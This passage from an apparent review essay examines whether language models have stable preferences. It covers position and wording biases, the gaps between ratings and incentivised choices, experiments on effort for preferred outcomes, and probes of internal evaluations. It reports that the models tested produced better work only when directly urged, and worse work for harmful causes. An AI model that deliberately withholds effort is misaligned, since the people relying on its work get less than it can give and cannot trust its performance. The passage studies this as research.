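Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. But a model's answers to hypothetical questions could be consistent without predicting what it does. Even if they did predict its behavior, that might not show that it has preferences in any richer sense. How consistent the answers are also depends on how researchers ask the questions.

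The order of the options has a large effect on some models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models on choices between questions to answer. Six were so biased toward one position that they would choose it at least 76% of the time when the options were equally attractive. Mazeika and colleagues deal with this by averaging over both orders. A model that always answers "A" then appears indifferent between all outcomes, although its answers show only a habit of choosing that letter.

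Wording also affects the choices models make. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between a premium product and a cheaper one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one made the premium choice about three and a half times as likely. Part of this is reasonable, since a treat is a different purpose. The smaller effect of the payment method is harder to justify. Models chose the premium product 36% more often when the buyer paid with a gift card than when the buyer paid from a checking account.

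*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that changing the prompt can also greatly shift how much a model acting as a travel agent seems willing to pay for features. Some of these changes concern the user, and a good travel agent should respond to them. A utility function fitted to one prompt may therefore describe a customer implied by that prompt.

The form of the answer also matters. Mazeika and colleagues let models reply freely to questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Free replies are a stricter test than choices between two options because many more answers are possible. Still, even with nothing at stake, the fitted utilities often failed to identify the model's answer.

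### From answers to actions

*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes how researchers have increasingly replaced survey-style questions with choices in detailed scenarios. But these choices can still be hypothetical. Wang and colleagues criticize an experiment in which researchers told a model that it controlled a runaway trolley and treated its answer as a revealed preference, although the model had no good reason to think it was controlling anything.

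In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), language models first rated how much they trusted human experts and algorithms, then chose which to rely on in a task with incentives. The typical model favoured the human 2.62 times as often in its ratings as in its choices. The ratio ranged from 1.29 for Claude 3 Sonnet to 8.52 for Claude 3 Haiku. These two models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models.

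In each trial run by Wang and colleagues, a model picked one of two tasks and then had to start on it. Because each choice led to its own task, there was no random draw across questions to distort the answers. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, to Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, from early 2026.

In one experiment, models chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many. They were generally more likely to choose the smaller number when the work was tedious, such as converting Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, even when the tedious and creative tasks had outputs of the same length. This difference was larger in models with greater general capability.

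More capable models also had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models. Without the six models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For tasks from different occupations, the correlation was only −0.25 after a similar exclusion. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep all the models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. This is right about transitivity, but some of the improvement may come from models becoming less biased towards one position, without any change in how they rank tasks.

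The researchers also gave each model 20 sessions of free time, each up to ten turns long, with a command line and web access. The models had written very similar essays when asked to write whatever they liked, and a labelling model classed 84% of those essays as contemplative. With tools, the models differed in ways that no one would have predicted from the essays alone. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run simulations such as Conway's Game of Life, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

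Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it says it prefers. They fitted utilities for seven models from 2025 and 2026, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, but not the most advanced models of the time. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. That outcome was either high or low in the model's ranking. Three other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

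If a model's utilities guide its work, it should try harder for outcomes it values more. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by 0.1 but lowers the model's utility by 0.05. The effort is worth making for an outcome worth 1, because 0.1 × 1 is more than 0.05, but not for one worth 0.2, because 0.1 × 0.2 is only 0.02. The table shows the results of changing the outcome and of three other changes to the prompt.

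| Prompt for the first entry | Prompt for the second entry | Judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not produce better work than a competition with no stated outcome. A direct appeal did improve their work, so the models had not already been doing their best.

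A model might not believe that the sponsor would fund anything. It would then have nothing to gain from better work, and the result would be compatible with the model having the fitted utilities. The harmful causes did make the work worse, which suggests the models took some account of the prize. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that models had probably been trained to avoid, so the worse work may be a learned response to harmful content.

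Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences were reflected in their advice about donations and in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model's answers may therefore be a better guide to what it recommends than to how hard it works.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a language model's answers predict its choices in games with several rounds. It estimates the model's preferences from answers given outside the games, then uses them to predict the outcome of the final round. In that round the model has no later decisions to plan for, so poor planning and discounting can't explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and about effects on the environment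 varied by game and language model.

Although no rounds follow the final one, the model may still be responding to how its partner behaved in earlier rounds, as Machina's mother responded to the toss that Benjamin had already lost. If so, the answers and the choices could both be accurate, and the researchers would need to ask about whole histories of play.

### Whether the model has preferences

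A program that always picks the alphabetically first option gives transitive answers, and a fitted ranking would predict all of them. If the program also chose its tasks alphabetically, the ranking would predict its actions too, but few people would say that the program wanted anything.

Whether this matters depends on what one means by a preference. Wang and colleagues mean a stable disposition to choose some things over others, and take no position on whether models have experiences. The alphabetical program has preferences in this sense, and so do the language models to the extent that their choices are stable. The theorem requires preferences only in this sense. Zhou and Ackerman are interested in desires that motivate behaviour, and conclude that forced choices do not reveal them. Their experiment is evidence against one kind of motivation in seven models, and they acknowledge that models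 might pursue preferences in other settings.

A model's internal activity provides another kind of evidence. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of this activity, to predict a model's fitted utilities. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities themselves. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trains similar probes on choices between tasks in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, to find evaluative representations. These encode how favourable something is to the model in its present context, not just what it is like.

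A probe can predict a model's choices even if the model contains nothing like an evaluation. If the model usually avoids harmful tasks, for example, a probe that detects harm will predict many of its choices. To tell whether the probe has found an evaluation, researchers have to change the activity it reads and see whether the choices change too.

It is also unclear whose preferences a probe would find. A chatbot normally predicts what a helpful assistant would say, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls this default character the Assistant persona. A prompt can ask the same model to play someone with opposite tastes. If both characters answer consistently and act as they say, the theorem gives each its own utility function, as it does for Ulysses in the harbour and at the island. But a user can change the model's character with a sentence, without anything like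 the sirens who changed Ulysses's preferences.
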